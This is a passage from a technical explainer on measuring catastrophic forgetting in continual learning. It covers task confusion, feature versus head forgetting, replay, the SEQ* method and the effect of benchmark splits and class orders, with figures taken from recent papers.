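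It is less clear how firm a limit task confusion imposes. Khademi Nori and Kim suggest that a classifier that prevents only forgetting can't score above 100/T percent, the score for recognising just one of T tasks. In their own Split MNIST results, several such methods score just under 20%, the limit for five tasks. But Learning without Forgetting's 30.2% over ten tasks is three times the 10% limit, and they acknowledge that some results in Masana and colleagues' survey also exceed the limit. The frozen message classifier exceeded it too, with 19.06% over fifteen tasks. A network can apparently separate some classes that it never compared, presumably because features it learned for one purpose also help with another.

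A generative classifier can learn two classes without seeing them together. It learns a separate model of what each class looks like and assigns an item to the class whose model fits best, so it has no boundaries between pairs to train. In Khademi Nori and Kim's tests, one such classifier scored 93.75% on the digits, against 98.23% for joint training. On the ten classes of CIFAR-10, it scored 56.02%, against 82.07% for joint training and 18.74% for sequential fine-tuning.

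There is also some disagreement about whether the two failures are separate in ordinary training with labels. *CroMo-Mixup* (2024) attributes task confusion in that setting to forgetting, which lets the features of classes from different tasks overlap. But the paper is about contrastive learning, where a network learns without labels, partly by pushing the features of different images apart. The experiment split CIFAR-100 into ten tasks and cycled through them one small batch at a time, so that the network had no chance to forget any. The contrastive network still separated classes from different tasks poorly, because it only pushed apart images from the same task. Task confusion can therefore arise without forgetting, at least when a network trains without labels.

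With labels, Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues estimated how much accuracy is lost when a network's features are never trained to tell apart classes from different tasks. They kept every image from every task, so there was no shortage of old data to cause forgetting. They trained one version's features to tell apart all the classes. They trained the other's features only to tell apart classes within the same task, and then trained its head on all the classes. On CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks, final accuracy was 66.8% for the first version and 56.6% for the second. With twenty tasks, the figures were 67.0% and 51.8%. The missing comparisons therefore lowered accuracy by about 10 points with ten tasks and about 15 with twenty.

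### The benefit of seeing data together

The network that learned cats and dogs before rabbits and ducks didn't get to compare the earlier classes with the later ones. *Forgetting, Plasticity, and Co-Observation* (Hess, Jha and colleagues, August 2026) argues that training in stages has a broader disadvantage, which would exist even if every stage contained every class. It calls the benefit of training on all the data together the co-observation effect. The proposed explanation is that a network tends to learn the simplest features that work on its current data. A feature that helps across the whole dataset may not be necessary for any single part, so a network that sees the parts one at a time may never learn it, even if it remembers everything it did learn.

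To separate this effect from forgetting, they compared four ways of training:

- Sequential training uses each part of the data in turn, starting from the weights that the previous stage produced.
- The ensemble saves a copy of that same network after every stage and joins the features from all the copies into one long list.
- Incremental joint training also proceeds in stages from the previous weights, but each stage uses all the data so far.
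- Offline joint training starts a new network and trains it once on everything.

In each case, Hess and colleagues froze the features and trained a linear probe on the full dataset, so that differences in the head wouldn't affect the result. The ensemble keeps every state the network was in, so it can't lose a feature. They attribute the gap between sequential training and the ensemble to forgetting, and the gap between the ensemble and incremental joint training to co-observation. The gap between incremental and offline joint training is a loss of plasticity, meaning the network becomes less able to learn after repeated rounds of training.

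They first tried this on a small problem where they controlled what each stage could teach. In the first task, the network learned to tell odd from even digits in clean images. In the second, it learned to tell small digits (0 to 4) from large ones (5 to 9) in images with heavy random noise. The test was to tell odd from even in noisy images, which draws on both tasks. Over three runs, the ensemble did better than sequential training, so some of the errors came from forgetting. Incremental joint training did better still. The ensemble had features for telling odd from even and others that worked in noise, but it had apparently not learned features that did both. Joint training had, although it also never saw a noisy image labelled odd or even.

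The main experiments used ordinary photographs. Hess and colleagues divided each dataset at random into four chunks, each containing the same classes, so neither a growing number of classes nor a missing comparison between classes could affect the result. Two of the training methods, Barlow Twins and I-JEPA, learn features without labels. The table gives the probe's accuracy, in percent, after the fourth chunk.

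| Dataset and training method | Sequential | Ensemble | Incremental joint | Offline joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, with labels | 64.64 | 70.39 | 74.29 | 75.18 |
| ImageNet-100, with labels | 78.27 | 80.55 | 82.75 | 83.68 |
| ImageNet-100, Barlow Twins | 69.25 | 71.25 | 73.50 | 76.42 |
| ImageNet-100, I-JEPA | 53.83 | 59.82 | 62.64 | 69.35 |

On CIFAR-100, sequential training ended 10.5 points below offline joint training. By this method, forgetting accounts for 5.7 of those points, the lack of co-observation for 3.9 and the loss of plasticity for 0.9. On ImageNet-100 with labels, forgetting accounts for 2.3 points and the lack of co-observation for 2.2. The co-observation gap was between two and four points in every row, and it persisted when ImageNet-100 was split into eight or twelve chunks.

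On CIFAR-100, the accuracy of sequential training rose with each chunk, from 60.8% after the first to 64.6% after the fourth. A measure based on drops in this accuracy would have shown no forgetting, but the ensemble result suggests that the network lost features worth almost six points while it was improving.

#### What the ensemble can stand for

After four chunks, the ensemble has the advantage of four times as many features as a single network. Hess and colleagues checked whether this mattered by compressing the joined features back to the original number with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the features vary most. For networks trained with labels, compression barely changed the ensemble's score, from 70.39% to 70.25% on CIFAR-100 and from 80.55% to 80.57% on ImageNet-100. It raised the Barlow Twins score slightly, to 71.53%, and lowered the I-JEPA score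 by a point, to 58.83%. Incremental joint training still scored higher in every case. The extra features could only have helped the ensemble, so they can't explain its lower scores.

The ensemble is a good stand-in for a learner that never loses a feature, since Hess and colleagues confirmed that its accuracy on a chunk's training images never declined once it had trained on that chunk. It is less like an ideal single network, which would also build on what it remembered. Each saved copy comes from a network that had already forgotten some of what it learned, which may have made it worse at learning the next chunk. To check this, Hess and colleagues built a second ensemble from networks that forget less because they were trained to reproduce their earlier outputs. It did no better with labels and only marginally better with Barlow Twins, so this effect is unlikely to explain much of the gap.

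Attributing the rest to co-observation is still partly an inference, because the gap includes the effects of any other difference between the two ways of training. Overfitting could be one of these effects. With the batch size and number of steps used on CIFAR-100, each stage of sequential training made about a hundred passes over a quarter of the images, while the last stage of incremental joint training made about 25 passes over all of them. A network that sees a small set of images that many times may learn their peculiarities. Such overfitting would also result from training on chunks separately, but it is a more ordinary problem than missing a pattern that runs across the chunks.

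The forgetting figure may err in the other direction and overstate forgetting. It is the gap between sequential training and the ensemble, and several networks together often do better than one even when none of them has forgotten anything. Compressing their features doesn't remove that benefit.

The sizes of the gaps can't be carried over to class-incremental learning either, where each stage brings different classes and both forgetting and the lack of co-observation are likely to cause much larger drops. Hess and colleagues don't claim that the lack of co-observation usually matters as much as forgetting. Because they trained their probe on all the data, their results show how well the classes could be predicted from the features, not how well a classifier's own head would predict them.

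#### What replay adds

The comparison also suggests that replay can do more than prevent forgetting. On ImageNet-100 with labels, replay with about 3% of each earlier chunk scored 79.41%, below the ensemble. With about 15% it matched the ensemble at 80.55%, and with about 30% it reached 81.27%. A method that only prevented forgetting shouldn't do better than an ensemble that forgets nothing, so storing about 30% seems to have restored some of the benefit of seeing old and new data together. Learning without Forgetting, which stores no old images, scored 79.93%.

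Hess and colleagues say replay with the 30% store closes half the gap between the ensemble and incremental joint training. By their figures, it closes about a third of the gap with labels, 60% with Barlow Twins and 14% with I-JEPA, where the difference from the ensemble is well within the margin of error. Still, when a replay method improves accuracy, less forgetting may not account for the whole improvement.

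### A definition based on consistent predictions

All the measures so far infer forgetting from accuracy. *Forgetting is Everywhere* (Sanati, Lee et al., 2025) proposes a definition that doesn't use accuracy. Under this definition, a learner that changes its predictions in response to new information hasn't necessarily forgotten anything. To isolate forgetting, the paper considers a learner that trains on its own predictions, which contain nothing new to it. If its predictions then change on average, it must have lost something.

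Suppose that a classifier gives a certain message a 70% chance of being about a transfer and a 30% chance of being about a bill. The tester makes many copies of the classifier and trains each one on the message with a label drawn from those probabilities, so that about 70% of the copies see "transfer" and 30% see "bill". Each copy's predictions will move toward the label it saw. If the update rule preserves what the classifier knew, these movements cancel out and the average prediction stays at 70% and 30%. In practice the tester would do this with many messages and several updates in a row. The propensity to forget after k such updates is

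Γ_k = D(predictions before the updates ‖ average predictions after k updates)

where D is a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. A value of zero means that the learner is consistent with itself.

Sanati and colleagues prove that a learner that updates its beliefs exactly by Bayes' rule always has zero propensity to forget, even if its model of the world is wrong. Its parameters can still change a great deal as data arrives, so a change in the weights isn't in itself forgetting. Ordinary neural network training doesn't follow Bayes' rule exactly, and they found a propensity above zero in every kind of deep learning they tried, including training on a single unchanging dataset. When they trained a small network class-incrementally on an artificial two-dimensional problem, the propensity jumped at the boundary between tasks.

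The definition is clearly better at separating forgetting from the other causes of a drop. The random guesser ignores its training data, so its predictions don't change and its propensity to forget is zero, instead of 16 points. A boundary that the classifier never learned doesn't count against it, because the test compares the classifier only with its own earlier state. The test can also detect changes in the predicted probabilities that leave the top answer the same, which accuracy misses.

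The propensity to forget doesn't replace the accuracy matrix, because it describes how the learner would respond to its own predictions at a given moment, not how much it lost when it trained on the actual next task. It is measured in units of divergence whose size depends on the problem, so it can't show how many points of a fall in accuracy from 98% to 10% are due to forgetting. A low value isn't necessarily good, because a classifier that learns nothing new also scores zero. In some of Sanati and colleagues' experiments, the networks that learned fastest had a moderate propensity to forget, not the lowest.

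## Is the loss in the features or in the final layer?

The fall from about 98% to about 10% on the customer messages could come from damage to the features, the final layer or both. If the features still separate the 150 intents, a company could repair the classifier by retraining only the final layer. Otherwise, it has to retrain the whole network.

### Probing for old classes

Testing the features with a linear probe takes four steps:

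1. Copy the network after some stage of training and freeze the weights that compute its features.
2. Replace the head with a new linear layer whose weights start at random.
3. Train only the new layer, on labelled examples of the old classes.
4. Measure its accuracy on test items, and repeat the whole procedure after later stages.

Let p(i,j) be the probe's accuracy on task j, using the features as they were after training on task i. Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025), in *Heads Collapse, Features Stay*, define two kinds of forgetting:

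shallow forgetting of task j = a(j,j) − a(i,j)

deep forgetting of task j = p(j,j) − p(i,j)

Shallow forgetting is the drop in the classifier's accuracy, whatever the cause. Deep forgetting is the drop that remains with a newly trained final layer.

The loss in the features can be very different from the loss in the final layer. Davari, Asadi and colleagues (2022), in *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning*, give an extreme case. If later training only shuffled the order of the features, the old final layer would multiply each feature by the wrong weight and its accuracy would collapse. A new final layer could undo the shuffle completely, because no information would be lost.

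Their experiments on photographs showed a milder version of this. When they trained a network on five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and then on the other five, its accuracy on the first five fell from about 85% to 64%, while a probe's fell only from 85.8% to 80.1%. Most of that smaller loss was in the last layers before the head, and features from the earliest layers became slightly more useful for the first task. With CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks, the network's accuracy on the first task fell from 82.2% to 20.8%, but a probe at the end still scored 64.8%. A network four times as wide scored almost the same with its own head, 21.2%, but 70.5% with a probe.

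In these tests the network was always given the task each image came from, so it chose among at most five or ten classes. Davari and colleagues left class-incremental learning for later work.

In *Can BERT Refrain from Forgetting on Sequential Tasks?*, Tao, Feng and Zhao (2023) studied this question for text because of a puzzling earlier result. Another group had found that BERT forgot much less if it replayed 100 old examples after every 10,000 new ones. Replaying 100 examples takes about four weight updates, which seems too few to relearn a task from scratch.

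Tao and colleagues trained BERT on five datasets of news, reviews, encyclopedia entries and questions, one after another, without replay. Models trained this way can score almost zero on their first task. But when the researchers froze BERT and trained a new head for each task, average accuracy was between 75.2% and 76.8%, depending on the order of the tasks, compared with 78.9% for joint training. They also saved a copy of the model every 5,000 examples and probed each copy on every task. BERT mostly kept its ability to classify examples from a task as it learned later ones.

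Each of these probes covered a single task, so none could detect confusion between tasks. Tao and colleagues examined the features directly and found that classes from different tasks had come to overlap, although classes from the same task had stayed apart. A single probe for all 33 classes might therefore have scored lower.

Zheng and colleagues used that stricter probe in *Learn or Recall?*, the source of the results on customer messages. They trained one linear layer on a mixture of all the tasks' data and made it choose among all the classes. They tested nine pretrained models (two sizes of BERT, two of GPT-2 and five of Pythia) on the customer messages and on datasets that covered banking queries, news and encyclopedia topics, relations between people or things named in a sentence, and the labelling of names in text.

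On the customer messages, the Pythia models' own accuracy collapsed, but their probe accuracy hardly fell from the second task onward. For Pythia-410m, it was 91.08% after all 15 tasks. Three methods designed to reduce forgetting ended with probe accuracies between 90.88% and 91.42%, so they barely changed how well the features separated the intents. Zheng and colleagues concluded that the forgetting was in the final layer.

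### How the head comes to favor recent classes

The recency bias described earlier can arise in the head even if the features never change. The usual training method turns the class scores into probabilities and, for each example, changes row k of the head by

change in row k = η × (y_k − q_k) × f(x)

where η is the learning rate, q_k is the probability that the classifier gave to class k, and f(x) is the list of features. The value of y_k is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. When training covers only new intents, y_k is always 0 for an old one, so every new message subtracts a little of its own features from all the old rows.

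That would do little harm if old and new messages had very different features, but Zheng and colleagues found that the features of all the messages point in nearly the same direction. Suppose a message about food expiration and a message about a new intent have features of the same length, with a cosine similarity of 0.9 (1 would mean exactly the same direction). A subtraction that lowers the food-expiration score of the new message by one point also lowers that score by 0.9 points for the message about food expiration. Meanwhile, the new intent's score rises for both messages.

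To check whether the old rows had moved, Zheng and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between each task's rows and the average features of every intent, once when the model had just learned the task and again after later tasks. If the head had forgotten nothing, these similarities would have stayed the same. They changed considerably in the sequentially trained head, and much less in probes trained at the same stages. When they kept Pythia frozen throughout and trained only the head, the features could not change, yet the old rows moved even further.

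Zheng and colleagues found that the newer rows were not longer than the old ones, and in the larger BERT model they were shorter. Longer new rows would have been another possible cause, since a longer row produces larger scores. Length can still reduce accuracy when the old rows are held fixed, which is why ignoring it raised the frozen classifier's accuracy from 19.06% to 75.96%.

### Holding the head still

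The classifier with 75.96% accuracy uses SEQ\*, a simple method that Zheng and colleagues built from these findings. SEQ\* freezes the features after the first task and freezes each task's rows when that task ends. If there are no stored examples of old classes, it also compares features and rows by direction only. An optional fourth step creates the rows for all future classes at the start, so that training on the first task pushes those rows away from that task's messages.

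The table gives the final average accuracy of Pythia-410m, in percent. The "best rival" is the best of six methods that replay generated examples of old classes.

| Dataset | Sequential fine-tuning | Best rival | SEQ\* | SEQ\* with future rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 (customer messages) | 9.26 | 47.09 | 75.96 | 84.51 |
| Banking77 (banking queries) | 14.88 | 57.00 | 53.76 | 67.12 |
| FewRel (relations) | 13.43 | 37.08 | 46.12 | 61.99 |
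| TACRED (relations) | 12.64 | 32.70 | 36.55 | 44.34 |
| Topic3Datasets (topics) | 19.66 | 74.45 | 50.77 | 70.56 |

Most of the improvement on the customer messages came from freezing the old rows. With a head that ignored length, freezing only the features gave 6.08%, and freezing only the old rows gave 64.28%. With only the old rows frozen, the features kept changing through all 15 tasks, but evidently not enough to make those rows useless. This is probably the best evidence in the paper that the head was the main problem, because it comes from the classifier's own answers and needs no probe.

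SEQ\* does worse when later classes overlap with earlier ones. The topic datasets include "Sci/Tech" in one task and "Computers & Internet" in another, and a classifier with frozen rows can't redraw the boundary between them. SEQ\* also failed on the smaller GPT-2 model, where it scored 4.55% on the customer messages, or 10.17% with future rows. Zheng and colleagues had trouble training a direction-only head on that model. Creating rows in advance requires knowing how many classes will arrive, and a company that adds intents as its business changes may not know this.

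### Why replay needs a large store

Replay should reduce recency bias, because some of the correct labels during training are old classes again. Lanzillotta and colleagues balanced replay by having every task contribute equally to each batch of training images. They varied the amount of old data stored from none to all of it, on CIFAR-100, Tiny-ImageNet and a set of bird photographs, each split into ten tasks.

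A small store of old images removed much of the deep forgetting. Shallow forgetting fell far more slowly as the store grew, and matched deep forgetting only when the store held nearly all the old images. The gap was large in the class-incremental and domain-incremental scenarios and smaller in the task-incremental one, where each task has its own head. Pretrained networks showed very little deep forgetting even with a tiny store.

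Their explanation is that the stored images contain too little information for the head to learn where an old class ends. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, so a 5% store keeps 25 of them. After long training, a network maps the training images of a class to almost the same point in feature space, which is called neural collapse. The fewer the images, the more tightly they cluster. Many boundaries can then separate the clusters perfectly, and training doesn't favor one over another. But the class's other images are more spread out, so a boundary that fits the 25 stored images may put some of the others on the wrong side.

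Lanzillotta and colleagues found that the features of the stored images vary in too few directions and that their class averages lie too far from the center. To measure the effect on Tiny-ImageNet, they built linear classifiers from the average and spread of each class's features, taking each statistic from either the full data or the stored images. Accuracy fell when the averages came from the stored images. It fell further, to below that of the network's own head, when the spread did too.

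They also have a theory of why a small store is enough for the features. It measures how well two classes separate by

separation = (distance between the class averages)² / (variance of class 1 + variance of class 2)

Without replay, the theory treats a forgotten class like one the network has never seen. The features that distinguish it lie in directions the current head doesn't use, and weight decay, a common training rule that steadily shrinks the weights, can wear them away. With replay, a share π of the class's structure stays in the directions that the head does use. In the limit of long training, the separation is then proportional to

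r² = π² / (1 − π)²

which is above zero for any store that isn't empty. This guarantees less than it might seem to. If π is 0.5, r² is 1, but if π is 0.1, r² is only 0.012. The result also assumes that replay produces a simple mixture of the two extremes, full retention and none.

Deep forgetting was substantial despite replay in one variant of the experiment. Lanzillotta and colleagues split CIFAR-100 into four tasks of 25 classes, kept 5% of the old images, and reduced the features to ten numbers. The losses are in percentage points.

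| Scenario | Shallow forgetting | Deep forgetting | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class-incremental | 52.27 | 26.15 | 26.12 |
| Domain-incremental | 46.38 | 35.07 | 11.31 |
| Task-incremental | 18.45 | 14.89 | 3.56 |

Ten numbers is an unusually tight limit for 100 classes, so these losses are probably larger than usual. Still, a new head could have removed only half of the forgetting in the class-incremental scenario, and less than half in the other two.

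### Recoverable with whose data?

A probe needs labelled examples of the old classes, and the classifier usually lost those classes because its trainers no longer had such examples. If they had all the data that Zheng and colleagues used for their probe, they could train on the old and new classes jointly. The probe accuracy of 91% therefore measures what someone with the old data could recover, while customers still get a classifier with 10% accuracy.

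In *Revisiting Continual Learning in Language Models*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the gap to joint training they could close by repairing the head. They trained three language models in stages on five groups of datasets, including the customer messages, then froze everything except the head and retrained it. Joint training averaged 96.38%.

| Training method | Accuracy before the repair | Accuracy after the repair | Share of the gap closed |
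|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential fine-tuning | 11.07% | 74.73% | 74.6% |
| L2KD | 40.72% | 95.56% | 98.5% |
| LAMOL_KD | 40.63% | 94.14% | 96.0% |
| PCLL | 41.63% | 94.51% | 96.6% |

The last three methods replay generated examples and also train the model to match an earlier model's outputs. Their features were apparently almost as good as those from joint training, although the models scored only about 41% with their own final layers. After plain sequential fine-tuning, a quarter of the gap remained.

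Kim and colleagues tested these repairs under generous conditions, adapting the head to each task before testing on it, so they describe the results as recoverable performance and not as ordinary class-incremental accuracy. They also tried a repair that a company could carry out in practice, adjusting the head once for all tasks with roughly one stored example per class. On a larger model, Llama-3.2-1B, this raised accuracy by an average of 23.8 points across four combinations of dataset and method. The gain is useful for so little data but well below the 53 to 64 points in the table, as one would expect if the head needs many examples to find the right boundaries.

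### Did the network have anything to forget?

A probe can score well using features the network had before it trained on the tasks, so high probe accuracy doesn't prove that the network remembers what it learned. On the customer messages, the probe scored 91.05% on Pythia-410m before the model had trained on any of them, and 91.08% after all 15 tasks. The features were already good enough, and training on the messages added almost nothing that later training could destroy, so this result can't show whether the network retains new learning.

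Pretraining isn't the whole explanation either. Zheng and colleagues repeated the experiment with Pythia models from different points in pretraining, including one with random weights. Even the model that started from random weights reached high probe accuracy on the intents after the 15 tasks, and a plot of its features showed some separation between intents before any training. Presumably even a random network gives similar features to messages that share words, and many intents have telltale words. A linear probe with 100 labelled examples per intent can use those similarities to distinguish many of the intents.

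On FewRel, a harder test, pretraining helped considerably, and the probe's accuracy for Pythia-410m rose from 52.18% before the first task to 77.39% after the last. Sequential fine-tuning clearly added information about relations to the features, and at least some of it lasted.

So a tester should also probe the network before it learns a task, to see how much the task added to the features, and probe an untrained network of the same design, to see how much the probe can achieve without trained features. Neither requires any new training in stages.

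#### Measuring the loss against the gain

Hess, Verwimp and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge Accumulation in Continually Learned Representations and the Issue of Feature Forgetting*, built the earlier probe into the measure itself:

relative forgetting of task j = [p(j,j) − p(i,j)] / [p(j,j) − p(j−1,j)]

Suppose a probe scores 70% on a task just before the network learns it, 85% just after, and 72% at the end. The network has lost only 13 points, but that is most of the 15 it gained by learning the task, so its relative forgetting is 13/15, or 87%.

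They applied this to a network that learned 19 tasks of five photograph classes each, and always tested it within one task. The features forgot much less than the head by the ordinary measure, but roughly as much by the relative measure. The relative measure also showed that nearly everything the network gained from a task disappeared during later ones, except for the first few tasks, whose probe accuracy stayed well above its starting point.

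Even there, the network hadn't necessarily retained what it had learned, since later tasks might have taught it the same general features again. To test this, Hess and colleagues took each of the first nine tasks in turn, trained a second network on the same sequence without that task, and compared the two networks' probe accuracy on it. Just after the first network learned the task, its accuracy was 12 to 23 points higher. By the end of the sequence, the second network, which had never seen the task, was only 0.1 to 2.3 points behind, and most of these gaps were within the margin of error.

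This is a strong objection to the claim that networks barely forget their features. It matters less to a company that only wants to repair its classifier, since the company can use the features whether they survived from the first task or came from later ones. But later tasks won't always produce useful features. If they had nothing in common with the first task, the twin would have learned nothing that helped with it, and the first network might have lost its features for that task without replacing them.

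The relative measure is unreliable when the gain is small, because it divides by the gain. For Pythia-410m on the customer messages, the overall gain was 0.03 points, so the result would be meaningless. Small gains are common with pretrained language models. Kim and colleagues found that learning a task raised the probe's accuracy on it by less than five points on average. When the gain is this small, it is better to report the gain and the loss separately.

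#### Changes that a new probe can hide

A new probe also adapts to the features it receives, so it can score well on features that have moved a long way. Kim and colleagues therefore added a measure that trains no classifier. In the main version, they sorted the features into clusters without using the labels, then checked how well the clusters matched the classes. The results generally fell between the severe forgetting suggested by the head and the almost complete retention suggested by the probe.

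When Llama-3.2-1B was fine-tuned sequentially on the banking queries, performance measured at the head fell by more than 82 points. The measure without a classifier fell by 3.71 points, but learning a task had raised it by only 6.06, so the features lost more than half of what they had gained. This agrees with the finding on photographs, which came from a different kind of network.

Another way to study the change is to try to reverse it. *Lost or Hidden?* (2026) describes a two-task test on photographs that used a linear correction to map the changed features back toward their earlier form. The correction restored most of the probe accuracy lost on the first task, so much of the information was still there but arranged differently. Recovery was incomplete for every training method except Learning without Forgetting, so some of the loss was more than a simple rearrangement, though a more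 flexible correction might have recovered more.

The remaining loss also depends heavily on the data. When Kim and colleagues repaired the head after sequential fine-tuning, the models came within about a point of joint training on TACRED but stayed about 44 points below it on FewRel. Both datasets cover relations between people or things named in a sentence. Zheng and colleagues saw probe accuracy on FewRel rise by 25 points during training. The two groups used different kinds of head, so their figures aren't directly comparable, but features can evidently improve throughout training and still end up far worse than those from joint training.

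## How do benchmark choices change the result?

Most published forgetting figures come from datasets originally collected for ordinary training. Researchers shuffle the classes and split them into groups, which serve as tasks. All the training examples of a class arrive together, and none return later unless the method stores them, although in real use old classes often reappear. The test items come from the original dataset's test set.

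The table lists some common versions, several of them from the survey by Masana and colleagues.

| Dataset | Classes | Common splits | Examples kept from old classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 10 tasks of 10; 20 tasks of 5; or 50 classes, then 10 tasks of 5 | None, 2,000 in total, or 20 per class |
| Tiny ImageNet | 200 | 10 tasks of 20, or 20 tasks of 10 | None, or a fixed share of each class |
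| ImageNet subset | 100 | 10 tasks of 10; or 50 classes, then 5 tasks of 10 | 2,000 in total |
| Full ImageNet | 1,000 | 25 tasks of 40 | 20 per class |
| CLINC150 (customer messages) | 150 | 15 tasks of 10 | None, or generated examples |

Even the same dataset name can refer to different sets of classes. Masana and colleagues use the first 100 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes as their subset. In *Hyperparameters in Continual Learning*, Cha and Cho (2024) drew two separate sets of 100 classes at random. They trained DER, a method that enlarges the network for every new task, with the same settings on both. Its final accuracy was 63.3% on the first set and 70.2% on the second, even though they had chosen the settings to suit the first.

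### Number and size of tasks

Splitting the same classes into more tasks usually lowers the score. *Two-Way Is Better Than One* (Xu and Krawczyk, 2026) compares methods that store no old images. On CIFAR-100, Learning without Forgetting ended at 31.9% with ten tasks and 17.6% with twenty.

The ranking of methods can change as well. Two of the methods, SDC and ADC, keep the average features of each old class and estimate how far later training has moved them. On Tiny ImageNet, ADC scored higher than SDC with ten tasks (32.3% against 29.5%) but lower with twenty (18.1% against 26.3%). Each new task requires another estimate, so less accurate estimates probably lower a method's score more when there are many tasks.

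Many papers put half of the classes in the first task, which makes the problem more like ordinary training. When CIFAR-100 is split into ten equal tasks, 91% of the pairs of classes span two tasks and can suffer task confusion. The share falls to 73% when the first task has 50 classes and ten tasks of five classes follow. The network also learns broader features before it has anything to retain. Masana and colleagues found that methods generally scored higher with the large first task. Some of the clearest gains were for methods that limit changes to the network, such as elastic weight consolidation and a baseline that freezes its features after the first task, both combined with replay.

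A large first task can therefore favor one kind of method over another. On Cha and Cho's second set of ImageNet classes, PODNet, which penalizes changes in the features, scored 57.5% with ten equal tasks and 65.5% with a first task of 50 classes followed by five tasks of ten classes each. MEMO, which enlarges the network, improved only from 61.9% to 62.8%.

The result also depends on how much the tasks differ from each other. On a dataset of faces from 1,000 people, Masana and colleagues found clear differences between methods. When they made each task a different dataset (flowers, indoor scenes, birds, cars, aircraft and human actions), no method clearly beat plain replay, and the methods that correct a bias toward recent classes lost most of their advantage.

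### The store of old examples

A fixed store of 2,000 images and a growing store of 20 images per class are the same size only once the classifier has learned 100 classes. After the first ten classes, the fixed store holds 200 images per class and the growing store holds 20. In Masana and colleagues' tests of plain replay on CIFAR-100, accuracy after two tasks was 65.7% with the fixed store and 49.9% with the growing one. After ten tasks, the figures were 37.9% and 34.6%. The gap between the two would be much larger in an average over all the stages than in final accuracy.

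The rule for choosing which images to keep can matter more than the type of store. BiC, a replay method that also corrects the scores of recent classes, ended at 42.9% accuracy when it kept images whose average features were close to the average of the whole class. It reached 39.9% with randomly chosen images and 25.3% with the images nearest to the boundary between classes, presumably because such images represent their class poorly.

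### Class order

With N classes in K tasks of M classes each, the number of possible class orders is

number of orders = N! / (M!)^K

The order of classes within a task doesn't matter, because the network trains on them together. Six classes split into three tasks of two can come in 90 orders. For 100 classes in ten tasks of ten, the number is about 10^92, so nobody can test them all. Researchers typically test three to five random orders and report the mean. Many use the random seeds 0, 42 and 1993.

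In *The Lie of the Average*, Lai, Zhou and colleagues (2025) checked this habit on a problem small enough to test every order. They divided the first six classes of CIFAR-100 into three tasks of two and trained each method on all 90 orders. They did the same with ImageNet-R, a collection of drawings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes.

The table shows the final average accuracy, in percent, of six of the methods on CIFAR-100. L2P, Hide-Prompt and RanPAC use a pretrained network. The first two train small extra inputs for it, called prompts, and RanPAC relies on the average features of each class. The last column shows accuracy under EDGE, the testing protocol that Lai and colleagues propose.

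| Method | Worst and best of all 90 orders | Lowest and highest of the three seeds | Lowest and highest with EDGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2P | 71.8 to 92.5 | 83.8 to 87.3 | 72.8 to 92.0 |
| Hide-Prompt | 72.5 to 91.2 | 79.7 to 90.7 | 73.0 to 90.8 |
| RanPAC | 98.5 to 98.8 | 98.7 to 98.8 | 98.7 to 98.8 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 12.5 to 39.0 | 26.2 to 27.5 | 12.5 to 28.2 |
| iCaRL | 36.3 to 53.3 | 43.0 to 43.0 | 38.5 to 43.3 |
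| MEMO | 21.8 to 56.7 | 36.5 to 51.2 | 35.7 to 56.7 |

The paper highlights a spread of up to 20 points for Hide-Prompt on CIFAR-100, but some other spreads are larger. CODA-Prompt, another prompt method, ranged from 18.7% to 57.8% on ImageNet-R. Part of each spread is presumably training noise, since repeating the same order wouldn't give exactly the same score.

These figures are accuracies, but they are also relevant to forgetting. Class order doesn't affect joint training, so if two orders differ by 20 points in final accuracy, their gaps to joint training also differ by 20 points. Average forgetting could differ by more or less than that, because it also depends on how well the classifier first learned each task.

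On ImageNet-R, the worst scores of the six methods trained from scratch were all between 10.1% and 12.9%. Random guessing among six classes would score 16.7%, so these classifiers had probably failed, and the test couldn't have shown any difference between them. Lai and colleagues instead take the similar scores as a sign that a hard order limits all designs alike.

#### How many orders are enough?

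Lai and colleagues calculate that estimating the mean to within ten points would take around 20,000 random orders of 100 classes. This seems far too high. Their derivation allows for a separate error for every possible order, but there is only one mean to estimate. The standard bound, Hoeffding's inequality, gives

number of orders = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

where ε is the allowed error and δ is the chance of exceeding it. For an error of 0.1 and a 5% chance, that is 185 orders. Even this assumes nothing about how much the scores vary. If their standard deviation is five points, the mean of three random orders has a standard error of about three points.

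Three orders can give a fair estimate of the mean, but not one precise enough to separate two methods that are a point apart. They are much worse at revealing the extremes. All three seeds gave iCaRL a score of 43.0%, although its true range was 17 points. The usual formula also makes the estimated variance a third too low on average, because it divides the sum of the squared deviations by three instead of two.

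#### EDGE

EDGE also uses three orders, but chooses two of them to be extreme:

1. CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, turns each class name into a list of numbers. The similarity of two classes is the cosine similarity of their lists.
2. For the hard order, a clustering algorithm puts similar classes in the same task. The algorithm then arranges the tasks so that neighboring ones are as different as possible.
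3. For the easy order, it spreads similar classes over different tasks and makes neighboring tasks as alike as possible.
4. The third order is random.

To compare candidate orders, EDGE uses

similarity score = K / [(K − 1)N] × (sum of the similarities between classes in neighboring tasks)

For the customer messages, a hard order might have one task full of banking intents followed by one about cooking. The idea is that the weights have to change more when the next task is very different. For most of the methods, accuracy on the 90 orders rose with the similarity score. The disruption from a very different task therefore seems to have mattered more than task confusion, which should be worst when similar classes are in different tasks.

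Lai and colleagues tested how well EDGE approximates the true distribution of scores by fitting a normal curve to its three results and comparing the curve with the results of all 90 orders. They did the same for the three seeds. They measured the difference with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to about 0.69. Over the 23 combinations of method and dataset, it averaged 0.33 for the three seeds and 0.21 for EDGE. EDGE was closer in 18 cases, tied in four and was worse in one.

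This is a clear but modest improvement. Five or six random orders did as well as EDGE's three, so a tester who can do a few more training runs could use random orders instead. EDGE also missed some extremes. It estimated MEMO's worst score on CIFAR-100 at 35.7%, when the true figure was 21.8%, and iCaRL's best score on ImageNet-R at 26.8%, when the true figure was 43.6%.

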